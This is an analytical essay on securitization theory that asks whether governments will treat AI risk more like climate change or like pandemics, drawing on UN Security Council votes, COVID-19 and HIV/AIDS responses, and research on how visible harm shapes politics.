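# AI risk as a security issue: is it more like climate change or a pandemic?

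## What securitization is and how to test a comparison with AI

Securitization, a term from international relations, is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. Terrorism went through that process after 2001. Politicians and campaigners have also tried to securitize migration, climate change and infectious disease, with mixed results. Since 2023, scientists, company heads and politicians have spoken of artificial intelligence (AI) in similar terms. Some fear what people might do with powerful AI systems. Others fear a loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control.

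Governments are still deciding how to treat the risks of AI, and writers trying to predict what they will do often compare AI with an older threat. Pandemics and climate change are two common choices, and they suggest different outcomes. COVID-19 led to closed borders and lockdowns within weeks, while decades of warnings about climate change have led to few exceptional measures.

### The Copenhagen School account

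The main theory of securitization comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde's *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Scholars call it the Copenhagen School, after the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, where Buzan and Wæver worked. In the 1990s, researchers in their field were debating whether "security" should mean only military defence or also cover poverty, human rights and the environment. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde kept survival as the core of the word's meaning, but asked instead how an issue becomes a security issue.

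Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introductory guide to securitization theory, describes three positions an issue can occupy. Governments may take no interest in it, handle it through ordinary politics, with public debate, budgets and the usual procedures, or treat it as a threat so urgent that those procedures no longer bind them. Issues move in both directions along this scale, and the move from emergency treatment back to ordinary politics is called desecuritization.

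On this account, speech moves an issue up. The philosopher J. L. Austin had pointed out that people use some sentences to do something rather than describe it, such as saying "I do" at a wedding to get married. A leader who declares that the nation's survival is at stake attempts something similar. The number of deaths does not determine whether the attempt works. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, yet governments used terrorism, not traffic accidents, to justify suspending civil rights.

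McDonald (2024), in *Emergency measures?*, illustrates the parts of the theory with the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The speaker, or securitizing actor, was George W. Bush's administration. The securitizing move was its claim that terrorism endangered the country's survival and called for exceptional action. The referent object, which is what the speaker wants to protect, was the United States and its citizens, and at times the wider international order. The audience, whose acceptance makes a move succeed, was the public and Congress. Public support for military action in Afghanistan came close to 90 per cent in October 2001, and Congress voted overwhelmingly for intervention there and, a year later, in Iraq. The measures included two wars, wider surveillance, new border controls, a Department of Homeland Security and restrictions on civil liberties that fell hardest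 on Muslim minorities.

The attacks did not make all this inevitable. McDonald cites Richard Jackson, who argues that the administration could have called them a crime, as was common with attacks by white extremists inside the United States. An invasion of Afghanistan would then have been less likely, and an invasion of Iraq less likely still.

The audience is the most troublesome part of the theory. For Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, an issue becomes securitized only when the audience accepts it as a security issue, but they said little about who the audience is or how an observer could recognise its acceptance. The review article *‘Securitization’ revisited* draws on Paul Roe's study of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Prime Minister Tony Blair won the vote in Parliament without winning over the public, and the invasion went ahead. An audience can therefore give moral support, a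 formal mandate, or both, and the decisive audience is the "enabling audience", whose agreement lets the government act. For AI, a vote in a parliament or the UN Security Council is therefore much stronger evidence of securitization than a poll in which most citizens say they are worried.

An audience can also accept that something is a threat without action following. McDonald reports that some analysts see this in climate change, where governments hesitate to take even modest steps.

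A later group of scholars, often called the Paris School, studied the routine work of security agencies rather than speeches. Its best-known members are Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, and its standard case is migration to Europe. Police officers, border guards and intelligence staff profile travellers, score risks and connect their databases. Over the years, this work makes migration a security matter even if no leader has declared an emergency. The measures need not look exceptional in law either. *‘Securitization’ revisited* gives the example of waiting zones inside airports, which seem to be outside normal rules but often rest on ordinary legislation. For AI, the equivalent would be export licences, security clearances for laboratory staff or government testing of models before release, all of which would be missed by someone looking only for a declaration of emergency.

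### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

If routine practice counts as securitization, almost any new regulation might qualify, and the term is no longer useful. Morsut and Rhinard (2025) raise this problem in *The collective securitisation of climate change* and address it by distinguishing threat from risk.

The distinction between threat-based and risk-based security goes back to Corry's article *Securitisation and 'riskification'*. Threat-based security deals with the direct causes of harm, and risk-based security with the conditions that make harm possible. For example, a government deals with a direct cause of wildfire when it hunts an arsonist, and with the conditions when it clears dry brush and limits building near forests. It can work on the conditions for decades without naming an enemy. Corry held that risk-based security is not a kind of securitization at all, so on his view much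 of what other scholars describe as the securitization of climate change was not securitization. Morsut and Rhinard put both on one scale, and the terms threat-based and risk-based securitization follow their usage.

Morsut and Rhinard distinguish threat from risk in practice by looking at the language people use about a danger, whose authority grows, and which tools governments adopt. The table adds ordinary politics for comparison.

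| | How people describe the danger | Who gains authority | Typical tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-based securitization | A direct threat to survival, often with an enemy, that calls for action now | Heads of government, armed forces, intelligence services | Force, emergency powers, closures and bans |
| Risk-based securitization | Weaknesses and conditions that could lead to grave harm and need constant watching | Scientists and technical agencies | Models, risk assessments, guidelines, precautionary rules |
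| Ordinary politics | One problem among many, with costs and benefits to weigh | Legislatures, ministries, courts | Laws, budgets and regulation under normal procedure |

If a government sent troops to shut down a data centre because a model there had escaped its operators' control, that would be threat-based securitization. Requiring every developer of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) to test for dangerous abilities and report the results would be risk-based securitization. A dispute over whether AI companies owe newspapers money for training on their articles is ordinary politics.

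The two lower rows are hard to distinguish. Food inspectors, for example, assess risks every day, but people don't usually think of them as security officials. The difference is that risk-based securitization involves a claim that the possible harm is grave enough to warrant precaution and priority that other issues do not get.

### Success, fade and misfire

The Copenhagen School calls a securitization "successful" once the audience accepts it, whether or not anyone becomes safer. Comparing climate change, pandemics and AI by their results therefore requires stricter terms.

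Success, in the stricter sense, means governments adopt measures that address the danger, so a speech or a summit declaration does not count. To check for success, an observer can name the measure (a law, a treaty, a funded agency with powers), show how it acts on a cause of the harm, and see whether it still operates after public attention has moved on.

Fade means that attention and measures lapse while the danger remains. The signs are expired laws, shrinking budgets and vacant posts at a time when specialists judge the danger to be as great as before. That judgment separates fade from healthy desecuritization, in which the danger has passed or ordinary law now handles it. The Copenhagen School generally welcomes a return to ordinary politics because it leaves room for open debate, while emergency politics tends towards secrecy.

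Securitization misfires when governments take exceptional measures that miss the danger or make it worse. The invasion of Iraq is a clear example. The Bush administration persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use, but he did not. Examples from health are subtler. *‘Securitization’ revisited* summarises Jeremy Youde's study of avian flu, which found that the language of security brought armed forces into a medical problem. It also shifted money and staff towards a single disease, which can leave a state more exposed to others, and widened the gap between Western states and the poorer countries those states blamed for the outbreak. Stefan Elbe saw a similar problem with HIV/AIDS, where soldiers may get medicine first if a government treats the disease as a security threat.

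An issue can go through more than one of these outcomes, as when a misfire discredits the cause and attention then fades. Measures that stay in force but are too weak for the danger count as success only to the extent that they reduce it. A move that wins no audience and produces no measures fails before any of the three terms applies.

All three definitions are also difficult to apply to AI because they refer to the danger itself, and informed people disagree about how large it is. Whether they see a lapsed law as good sense or as fade will depend on whether they think the fear of AI is exaggerated. The fairest yardstick is the findings of independent scientific assessments from the time, though these also leave much unsettled.

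### Who has compared AI with what

The best-known comparison is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the non-profit Center for AI Safety released in May 2023. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta had not signed. In terms of securitization theory, the statement was a securitizing move with humanity as its referent object, which scholars call macrosecuritization. The people who made this move could not order any measures themselves, and the statement does not name any.

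The sentence places AI risk beside pandemics and nuclear war in importance. It contains no claim that the politics of AI will resemble the politics of disease. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, went further in the press release. He said the public was not thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and concluded that institutions for AI should be in place before anything goes wrong. His comparison is about preparation and does not include climate change, although climate scientists were among the signatories.

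Less than four months later, the pandemic and climate comparisons appeared together in the *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*. The head of the European Commission read the extinction sentence to the European Parliament, then praised the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, and asked for something similar for AI. She also proposed finishing the EU's AI law, working towards global minimum standards and opening European supercomputers to AI start-ups. Her description of the danger was threat-based, but her remedies were partly risk-based and partly ordinary industrial policy, so a single quotation from a leader is poor evidence of how a government is treating an issue.

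Stéphane Chatonsky, an Australian company director who invests in AI firms, makes the fullest case for treating AI risk like climate change. *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (Chatonsky, 2026) contrasts the treaties, disclosure rules and spending on climate change with the few underfunded institutes and voluntary promises that address loss of control over AI. He wants an intergovernmental panel on AI under the United Nations, independent of the laboratories and of any one government, with a new assessment perhaps every six months. He concedes that AI has nothing comparable to the thermometers, satellites and ice cores used to measure climate change. This weakens his proposal, because the IPCC summarises a mature science, while a panel on AI would have to start by building the measurements.

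The pathogen comparison returned in September 2026, after a summit in Washington between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The two leaders had endorsed a formal dialogue on AI, and the American side had proposed a channel for each country to notify the other of serious AI incidents. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) is an objection to judging such plans against the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Yang argues that most AI risk, unlike nuclear weapons, is not confined to a handful of states, known places and a chain of command. He points to OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many models, and where Chinese models grew from a small minority of traffic in February to a majority in September. He thinks the two countries need an early-warning system.

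Yang is persuasive on the hotline, which assumes that two capitals control the danger. His figures support the comparison with a virus less well. They show that AI models spread quickly across borders because developers choose them, whereas a virus spreads whether or not anyone wants it. A popular model is also not necessarily dangerous.

These writers use their comparisons to rank a danger, describe how it spreads, or recommend an institution. None of them tries to predict whether governments will act on AI risk, lose interest or act badly. A comparison that works for the first three purposes may still fail at prediction.

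### When an analogy predicts

An analogical argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines it, cites accepted similarities between two things to support the conclusion that they are alike in some further way. For political cases the pattern looks like this:

- Case A has feature F and ended in outcome O.
- Case B also has feature F.
- Therefore case B will probably end in outcome O.

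The pattern alone doesn't make the conclusion likely. The conclusion holds up only if F helped bring about O in case A and nothing in case B prevents F from doing the same. The current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a strong example from engineering. Engineers can use a model made of flowing liquid to predict the stresses in a planned structure because equations of the same form govern both, even though the liquid looks nothing like the structure. In *A causal approach to analogy*, Pietsch, a philosopher of science, separates predictive analogies from conceptual ones. This distinction is useful for AI too, since a comparison can help people think about AI without giving any grounds for a forecast.

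Political leaders often choose analogies for poor reasons. The standard study is Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992), on the historical parallels American leaders drew when they decided to fight in Vietnam. Hornstein (2021), in *Afghanistanization*, applies Khong's ideas to the Obama administration, which compared Afghanistan to Vietnam. Two habits probably influenced that choice: picking a past case "on the basis of superficial similarities" and picking whichever case comes to mind most easily. People looking for a comparison with AI in 2023 had just lived through COVID-19, which is a reason to check the pandemic comparison with extra care. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* also draws on Khong, and argues that the weakness is in analogical reasoning itself, whether someone is choosing a restaurant for a date or deciding on a war.

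McDonald's comparison of terrorism and climate change shows how the test works on a real case. In 2001 both threats were uncertain, and governments proposed to manage both through precaution and prevention. Climate change was the more fundamental danger to life. Yet the United States, Britain and Australia fought wars over terrorism and took no exceptional measures on climate change. Someone reasoning from the threats' features would have expected these countries to treat the two alike or put climate change first, so the shared features did not drive the response.

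McDonald attributes the difference mainly to the beliefs of the leaders in office, and partly to how immediate each danger seemed, whether a state could act on it alone, and what action would cost. Another government may treat the same danger differently, which limits any forecast based on the nature of the danger. A danger's features can make an outcome more or less likely, but they don't determine it.

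A resemblance between AI and an older case can therefore support a forecast about AI only if the feature shaped what happened in the older case and AI really has it. The first condition is harder to establish, because climate change and pandemics differ in many ways at once. Identifying which difference mattered takes evidence about why governments acted when they did, beyond a comparison of the two cases. Neither case provides much evidence about rivalry between states over a prize, so that evidence has to come from elsewhere. Both cases can inform a forecast about AI on five other features: the visibility of harm, triggering events, the time horizon, attribution to actors and the role of experts.

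## How climate change and pandemics fared as security issues

The United Nations Security Council is the closest thing to an enabling audience for dangers that cross borders. Since 2000, governments have asked it to treat HIV/AIDS, Ebola, COVID-19 and climate change as security issues, and since 2023 it has also debated AI. Five of its fifteen members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the other ten serve two-year terms. A resolution needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting no.

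Small differences in wording affect what the UN Security Council can do. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, it can order sanctions or military action once it finds a "threat to the peace". When a dispute is only "likely to endanger" peace, the Council can investigate and make recommendations.

| Date | Text | Wording on the danger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2000 | Resolution 1308, HIV/AIDS | May pose a risk to stability and security if unchecked | Unanimous |
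| 20 July 2011 | Presidential statement, climate change | May in the long run aggravate existing threats to peace | Agreed by all members |
| 18 September 2014 | Resolution 2177, Ebola | Is a threat to international peace and security | Unanimous |
| 31 March 2017 | Resolution 2349, Lake Chad Basin | Climate change is one of several factors harming the region's stability | Unanimous |
| 1 July 2020 | Resolution 2532, COVID-19 | Is likely to endanger international peace and security | Unanimous |
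| 13 December 2021 | Draft resolution, climate change | Poses a key risk to global peace, security and stability | 12 for, 2 against, 1 abstention; Russian veto |

The UN Security Council used its strongest wording only for Ebola. Russia vetoed a draft resolution on climate change that described it only as a risk.

### Climate change at the Security Council

The United Kingdom put climate change on the UN Security Council's agenda for the first time on 17 April 2007. *Climate change and environmental security* notes that the debate emphasised the threat of climate-related conflict. It ended without an agreed text. Four years later, Germany obtained a presidential statement, which is weaker than a resolution and needs the consent of all fifteen members. As of November 2025, this was still the only text the Council had agreed on climate and security as a subject in its own right, according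 to the *November 2025 Monthly Forecast* from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council.

Supporters had more success with particular places. Resolution 2349 deals mainly with the armed group Boko Haram around Lake Chad, where Cameroon, Chad, Niger and Nigeria meet. In one paragraph, the Council recognised that climate change contributed to instability there through drought, land degradation and food shortages, and called for risk assessments and risk management strategies, which are typical tools of risk-based securitization. In 2018 the Council added similar language to the mandate of its political mission in Somalia, and more mandates followed. By January 2026, 11 missions reflected the subject in some form, according to the Danish Institute for International Studies' *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council* (2026).

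Pressure for a general resolution grew at the same time. An open debate in January 2019 drew an unprecedented number of speakers, according to Climate Diplomacy. In July 2020, Germany's foreign minister announced an informal group of experts to advise Council members. Ireland and Niger then wrote a draft that would have been the first stand-alone resolution on the subject, according to Security Council Report's *Climate Change and Security* (2021), published two days before the vote.

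The draft was cautious. It mainly asked the UN Secretary-General to make climate-related risk a central part of the organisation's strategies for preventing conflict. Ireland's ambassador called it "a modest step". Of the UN's 193 member states, 113 co-sponsored it.

Twelve Council members voted in favour on 13 December 2021. India and Russia voted against, and China abstained. India's vote could not block the text, but Russia's could. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*, a press summary of the meeting, sets out the reasons of all three:

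- Russia objected to a direct link between climate change and international security. Its ambassador said the sponsors were diverting attention from the real causes of conflict in particular countries, and that the UN's climate convention was the proper forum.
- India said the Council neither works by consensus nor reflects the interests of developing countries. It accused the sponsors of covering up a lack of progress under the climate convention, and demanded $1 trillion in climate finance from rich countries.
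- China accepted that climate change could affect peace, but called the connection complex. It warned that the resolution could give developed countries new excuses to avoid their historical responsibilities, and stressed "the need to avoid securitization of climate issues".

India's and China's objections were mainly about who would decide and who would pay, and neither country denied that climate change was a serious problem. Russia went further, and its ambassador told the Council that the draft would turn "a scientific and socio-economic issue into a politicized question", VOA reported.

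Some supporters doubted that a vote was wise. France, Kenya and Vietnam had backed the draft in negotiations but did not co-sponsor it, according to Crisis Group, an organisation that studies armed conflict. France feared that a Russian veto would set back the Council's discussion of climate. Kenya voted for the text but told the meeting that adopting it without broad agreement carried profound risks.

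By late 2025 a general resolution was less likely than in 2021. The United States had voted for the 2021 draft and criticised Russia for blocking it. But at a meeting on 6 November 2025, the US representative said the UN should go "back to basics", which for the Council meant work directly related to peace and security, according to the UN's summary, *Highlighting Rapidly Growing Links between Climate and Conflict*. Russia repeated its objection. China was willing to discuss climate case by case, in conflicts already on the Council's agenda. The United States and Russia would therefore probably veto a new draft, and China's position would be uncertain.

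The Danish Institute for International Studies advises supporters not to pursue a general resolution on climate and security for now and to defend the language already in mission mandates. It suggests that in some settings they speak of floods, droughts or food shortages instead of "climate change". They also have fewer votes. Nine Council members backed joint pledges on climate and security in 2025, but the United Nations' *Joint stakeout on Libya* from February 2026 lists seven.

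The mission mandates also last only as long as the missions. Security Council Report's *Monthly Forecast August 2026* (2026) describes an American campaign to cut costs and close missions. A mission in Yemen closed in March, and the UN's political mission in Somalia was due to close on 31 October. Somalia was one of the first places where the Council included climate in a mandate.

### Who wants climate change treated as a security issue

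Arias (2022) argues in *Who Securitizes?* that countries' support for treating climate change as a security issue depends more on control over the agenda than on how exposed they are to it. When an issue moves to the UN Security Council, the Council's members gain power over it and other countries lose some. Permanent members should therefore be keener than average to describe climate change as a security problem, and small island states less keen, even though rising seas threaten the existence of some of them.

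Arias used a machine-learning model to classify what states said about climate change in the UN General Assembly's annual debates from 1970 to 2014. In her summary for Columbia SIPA, she reports that permanent members of the Security Council were 5.4 percentage points more likely than other states to present it as a security issue, while small island states were 6.4 points less likely. The island states mentioned security implications such as rising seas, but not in a way that suggested the Council should deal with them.

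Island governments have reasons to be wary of the Security Council taking up climate change. They also care about it as a matter of international law, human rights and development, which the Council might set aside. According to Arias, this happened with HIV/AIDS after 2000, when the Council's approach sidelined the economic and human rights sides of the epidemic and most developing states no longer had a say. By contrast, every island state has a vote in the General Assembly.

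This evidence is limited. The speeches end in 2014, before the Paris Agreement and the 2021 vote. An average over the five permanent members is also a poor guide to any one of them, since Russia and China have resisted Council action while Britain and France have promoted it. Classifying the speeches is hard too. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had people and language models sort texts from 14 political science studies, and included Arias's study as a deliberately difficult case because scholars struggle to define climate securitization.

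Arias also concludes that most UN members would oppose a substantial role for the Council. The 2021 draft's 113 co-sponsors seem to contradict her, although the draft offered the Council only a small role. Island states have also taken part in the security debate. In 2009, Pacific island states led the General Assembly to adopt Resolution 63/281, on the possible security implications of climate change. Rasheed (2023) argues that small islands' engagement in the Council's debate could help overcome some of the problems of securitizing climate change internationally.

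Recent speeches by island leaders still fit her argument fairly well. At the UN climate talks in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, the vice president of Seychelles said his country's survival was at stake. He used the language of threat-based securitization, but he asked for a stronger UN fund to compensate countries for climate damage, according to ETV Bharat's *UK Appoints Climate Security Envoy As Thunberg Criticizes COP31 Leaders* (2026). That fund is part of the climate negotiations, where Seychelles has a seat.

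### How far climate securitization succeeded

At the international level, the sponsors failed to get the UN Security Council to recognise climate change in general as a security issue. They persuaded most of the UN's members but not the enabling audience, which in practice includes every state with a veto. The regional resolutions did produce measures that may help a peacekeeping mission plan for drought, but these do not reduce greenhouse gas emissions, so they are a small success at best, and they have begun to fade as missions close.

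Most international work on emissions takes place under the UN climate convention and the 2015 Paris Agreement, through ordinary diplomacy and risk-based planning. The results are better than the Council's record suggests. Climate Action Tracker, an independent group that estimates the effect of national policies, reported in November 2026 that governments had cut projected warming by one degree Celsius in the first five years after Paris. Progress then stalled for five years. Even if countries kept all their promises, the world would be about 2.6°C warmer by 2100 than before industrialisation. The early gains would fade if governments repealed the laws behind them.

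National governments differ widely in how they treat climate change as a security issue. In January 2021, President Joe Biden signed an order placing it at the centre of American foreign policy and national security. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025 and again withdrew the United States from the Paris Agreement. Climate change therefore faded as a security issue in American policy while the danger remained.

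In Britain, by contrast, the foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, called climate change and the loss of nature an urgent national security issue in a September 2026 speech, published as the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *What climate security means now* (2026). He wanted generals and intelligence staff to take up the subject along with environmental campaigners. Two months later the government appointed Madeleine Alessandri, who had chaired the committee that oversees British intelligence assessments, as special representative for climate security. Miliband said in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary speech on climate security at COP31* (2026) that he saw the security argument partly as a way to build a wider coalition for climate action.

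Britain plans to include climate in threat assessments and contingency planning, manage shocks better, and reform finance for fragile states. These plans are risk-based and too recent to judge. Neither Britain nor the UN has used the security label for climate to justify measures as harmful as those that followed the 2001 attacks, so misfire has not been the main problem so far.

### Diseases at the Security Council

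HIV/AIDS was the first disease the UN Security Council treated as a security issue. *Human security as biosecurity* (Albert, Baez and Rutland, 2021) dates the official declaration to 10 January 2000, when the Council met to discuss AIDS in Africa. Its first resolution on the disease, Resolution 1308, came six months later and used weaker language. The Council asked for HIV prevention training for peacekeepers and encouraged countries to offer them voluntary testing and counselling, measures that covered very little of a worldwide epidemic.

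Far more happened outside the resolution. Arias credits the Council's attention with dramatic increases in funding for HIV/AIDS. She says malaria, tuberculosis and Ebola received no such attention and much less money. Ebola is a poor example, because the Council took it up in 2014. HIV funding also rose for other reasons, including years of pressure from activists and a steep fall in drug prices. The Council's meeting probably helped, but her comparison doesn't show how much.

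The money paid for large-scale treatment. An international fund for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria opened in 2002, and the United States began its global AIDS programme, PEPFAR, in 2003. UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS agency, estimates that annual deaths fell from about 2.1 million in 2004 to about 630,000 in 2024. HIV/AIDS was therefore a success at both levels for roughly two decades. The American freeze on foreign aid in January 2025 endangered some of this progress.

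SARS, a deadly new respiratory virus, spread from China to about thirty countries and territories in 2003. Andrew Price-Smith's research, cited by Albert and colleagues, found moderate changes to institutions within countries but only "ephemeral change" at the global level. The World Health Organization (WHO) gained influence during the outbreak and lost it afterwards. The main legacy was the 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on how states detect and report outbreaks. By 2013, 110 of 195 states had not built the basic capacities the revised rules required, such as laboratories and disease surveillance. Sara Davies, whose work Albert and colleagues also cite, thought it more likely that these states were struggling to meet the requirements than that their commitment had faded.

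In September 2014, as Ebola spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, the UN Security Council unanimously declared the outbreak a threat to international peace and security. The next day, the UN set up its first emergency health mission.

COVID-19 was larger than any of these outbreaks, and the Council was slower to act on it. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. On 23 March, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global ceasefire so that aid and medical care could reach people in war zones. The Council did not back the call until 1 July, when it adopted Resolution 2532.

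The delay came mainly from a dispute between the United States and China over the WHO. The Trump administration accused the organisation of helping China conceal the outbreak and did not want a favourable reference to it. China wanted the WHO mentioned. France and Tunisia, which wrote the draft, tried a compromise that referred to specialised health agencies without naming any, and the United States blocked it on 8 May. The final text does not mention the WHO.

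In its first resolution on Covid-19, the UN Security Council demanded a general halt to fighting in all conflicts on its agenda and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days. It exempted military operations against Islamic State, al-Qaeda and associated groups. The wars in Yemen and Afghanistan continued. A second resolution, in February 2021, called for vaccination in conflict zones. All fifteen members had accepted that the pandemic was likely to endanger peace, but this did little to change the conflicts themselves. The Council's response was too weak to be more than a marginal success.

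Many national governments had acted months earlier, with border closures, lockdowns and spending on a scale rare in ordinary politics. By October 2020, as Albert and colleagues point out, COVID-19 was killing more people worldwide each day than had died in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Public money also helped companies develop vaccines in under a year. In 2022, Oliver Watson and colleagues used a model to estimate that the first year of vaccination prevented about 14 to 20 million deaths. On that evidence, the response was a success in many countries.

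Some of the emergency response to COVID-19 misfired, as governments hoarded vaccines and kept emergency powers longer than they needed them. In her master's thesis, *The ‘War’ on COVID-19 and the Global Impact on Human Security*, Ruskova (2022) argues that governments securitized the virus out of narrow national interest, and that the language of war weakened international cooperation. She recommends a prompt return to ordinary politics once conditions allow. Her criticism is stronger on cooperation than on domestic measures, where it has to be weighed against the deaths that vaccines prevented.

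### What remained after COVID-19

Governments began work on new rules during the pandemic. On 1 December 2021, the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty. This was less than two weeks before Russia's veto on climate. A separate group worked on amending the International Health Regulations, which already bound almost every country.

The Assembly adopted changes to the Regulations on 1 June 2024, and they took effect on 19 September 2025. The changes create a new alert level, the "pandemic emergency", above the existing international health emergency, and require states to name a national authority to carry out the Regulations. They also set up a committee to support implementation and a mechanism to help poorer countries find funding. These provisions address slow reporting and weak laboratories, which are known to give outbreaks time to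 spread. But the shortfall after 2005 is a reason to wait before calling them a success. The United States formally rejected the changes in July 2025.

The treaty was harder to negotiate. Governments missed their first deadline in May 2024 and adopted the Pandemic Agreement a year later, on 20 May 2025. In committee the day before, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained. The Agreement covers prevention, research and the supply of medical products. It also states that the WHO gains no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccine mandates, so the forceful measures used against Covid-19 remain up to national governments.

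Negotiators left the hardest dispute, over pathogen access and benefit-sharing, to an annex. Laboratories and drug companies need samples and genetic data from new outbreaks quickly, and many of those outbreaks begin in poorer countries. In return, these countries want a guaranteed share of the resulting vaccines and treatments. Under the Agreement's broad terms, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of their production in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. The remaining details are left to the annex, including who must sign contracts and what companies owe for using samples when there is no emergency.

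The World Health Assembly asked for a finished annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement by its May 2026 session. No country can sign the Agreement until the Assembly has adopted the annex, and the Agreement takes effect only after 60 countries have ratified it. The WHO's earlier treaty on tobacco control needed 40 ratifications and took 21 months from adoption to entry into force. At that pace, an agreement opened for signature in mid-2026 would not bind any country before 2028, eight years after COVID-19 began.

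The United States will probably not be among the first to join the pandemic treaty. On 20 January 2025, Trump ordered the country to withdraw from the WHO and stop taking part in the treaty talks. The withdrawal, for which he cited the organisation's handling of COVID-19, took effect on 22 January 2026. The United States had been the WHO's largest funder, and the organisation cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth.

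International reform after COVID-19 has had mixed results. The amended International Health Regulations are in force for most countries, but the Pandemic Agreement depends on terms that were left for later negotiation. The American withdrawal from the WHO counts as fading commitment, but it came more from hostility to the organization than from a loss of interest in pandemics, so greater public attention might not have prevented it.

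### Two profiles

Climate change has moved slowly as a security issue. Governments have brought it to the UN Security Council repeatedly since 2007, with similar arguments on both sides each time. The resulting measures have been mostly risk-based, including assessments, expert groups, envoys and occasional paragraphs in mission mandates. None was very forceful, but some have lasted for years.

Unlike climate change, COVID-19 led within weeks to threat-based measures that many people would have thought impossible a month before. Governments lifted most of them within about three years, often rightly, because vaccines and immunity had reduced the danger. They should have kept preparing for the next pandemic after that, but they have done less well at this.

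HIV/AIDS is an exception to this contrast. It spread slowly, and Albert and colleagues report that more than two decades passed before governments treated it as a security issue. The response then lasted another two decades and saved millions of lives. The politics of a pandemic can therefore be slow and lasting, so "pandemic" is too broad a category to support a forecast about AI.

The level of government matters too. COVID-19 had a sudden and forceful effect on national politics, but the Security Council argued for months and then passed a resolution that achieved little. The first five years after the Paris Agreement were an exception for climate change, because governments made more progress than in the next five. Several parliaments declared a climate emergency in those years, but the progress did not depend on emergency powers or on a general resolution from the Council.

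## How visible the harm is

COVID-19 drew a forceful response within weeks, while HIV/AIDS took two decades to reach the UN Security Council. One difference is how soon people could see the harm. Most people who became ill with COVID-19 had symptoms within days of infection. People with HIV could feel well for ten years, and the virus had spread to several continents before American doctors described the first cases in 1981. Stigma also slowed the response, because many early patients were gay men or injected drugs.

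Harm affects political beliefs through a series of steps, any of which can fail. Someone suffers the harm, and it leaves evidence, such as a doctor's report or a thermometer reading. People then have to see that evidence and connect it to the danger.

### Climate change as weather

When an elderly woman dies at home in a heatwave, her doctor will often write heart failure on the death certificate. Researchers find deaths like hers only later, by comparing how many people died that summer with how many they would expect at milder temperatures. Joan Ballester and colleagues used a similar method to estimate that heat killed about 61,700 people in Europe in the summer of 2022. They published the figure a year later, and most of those people still can't be identified. Researchers need another model to estimate how many of them would have lived without global warming.

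Climate is an average over decades, but people experience it as weather. In 2012, Patrick Egan and Megan Mullin compared Americans' survey answers with the temperature where they lived. For each 3.1°F (1.7°C) by which the past week had been warmer than normal, people were about one percentage point more likely to agree that there was solid evidence of global warming. People do connect weather to climate, but a single warm week is very poor evidence of a trend, and a cold week makes them less likely to agree that the planet is warming.

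In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), the literary scholar Rob Nixon calls harm of this sort "slow violence", meaning destruction that happens gradually and out of sight, spread over time and space, so that people usually don't regard it as violence. One of his examples is the Marshall Islands, where the United States carried out 67 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1948 and 1958. Severely deformed babies were still being born there in the 1980s, long after most Americans had forgotten the tests. Nixon argues that falling bodies and burning towers have more political impact than a slow build-up of greenhouse gases, and that the victims of slow violence tend not to be counted.

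Nixon argues from cases and doesn't measure the effect. He also thinks writers can partly overcome it, as Rachel Carson did in 1962 with *Silent Spring*, her book about the pesticide DDT. The progress governments made in the five years after the Paris Agreement fits this more hopeful view. Low visibility makes action on climate change harder but doesn't rule it out.

The astronomer Martin Rees describes climate change as in some ways "a slow-motion version of COVID-19" in his preface to Beard, Rees and colleagues' *The Era of Global Risk* (2023). He says that a slow catastrophe fails to engage the public or politicians, and that politicians readily prepare for floods and terrorist attacks but have little reason to deal with slower threats unless voters demand it.

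### Pandemics and the prevention paradox

In March 2020, people around the world saw pictures of army lorries carrying coffins out of Bergamo in northern Italy. Hospitals were full, and governments published the number of deaths every day. The WHO later estimated that the pandemic had caused 14.9 million deaths by the end of 2021, far more than the roughly 5.4 million that countries had reported. But the reported deaths came quickly and were enough to convince people of the danger.

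The harm from COVID-19 was harder to see in the first weeks. American officials announced what they believed was the country's first death from the disease on 29 February 2020. In April, tests on stored tissue showed that a woman in Santa Clara County, California, had died of it on 6 February. The virus had been spreading there while almost nobody was looking for it.

Pandemics can also become invisible again if governments respond well. People often call this the prevention paradox: successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed. (The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, who coined the phrase, meant something else by it, namely that a measure can help a population a great deal while offering little to each person in it.)

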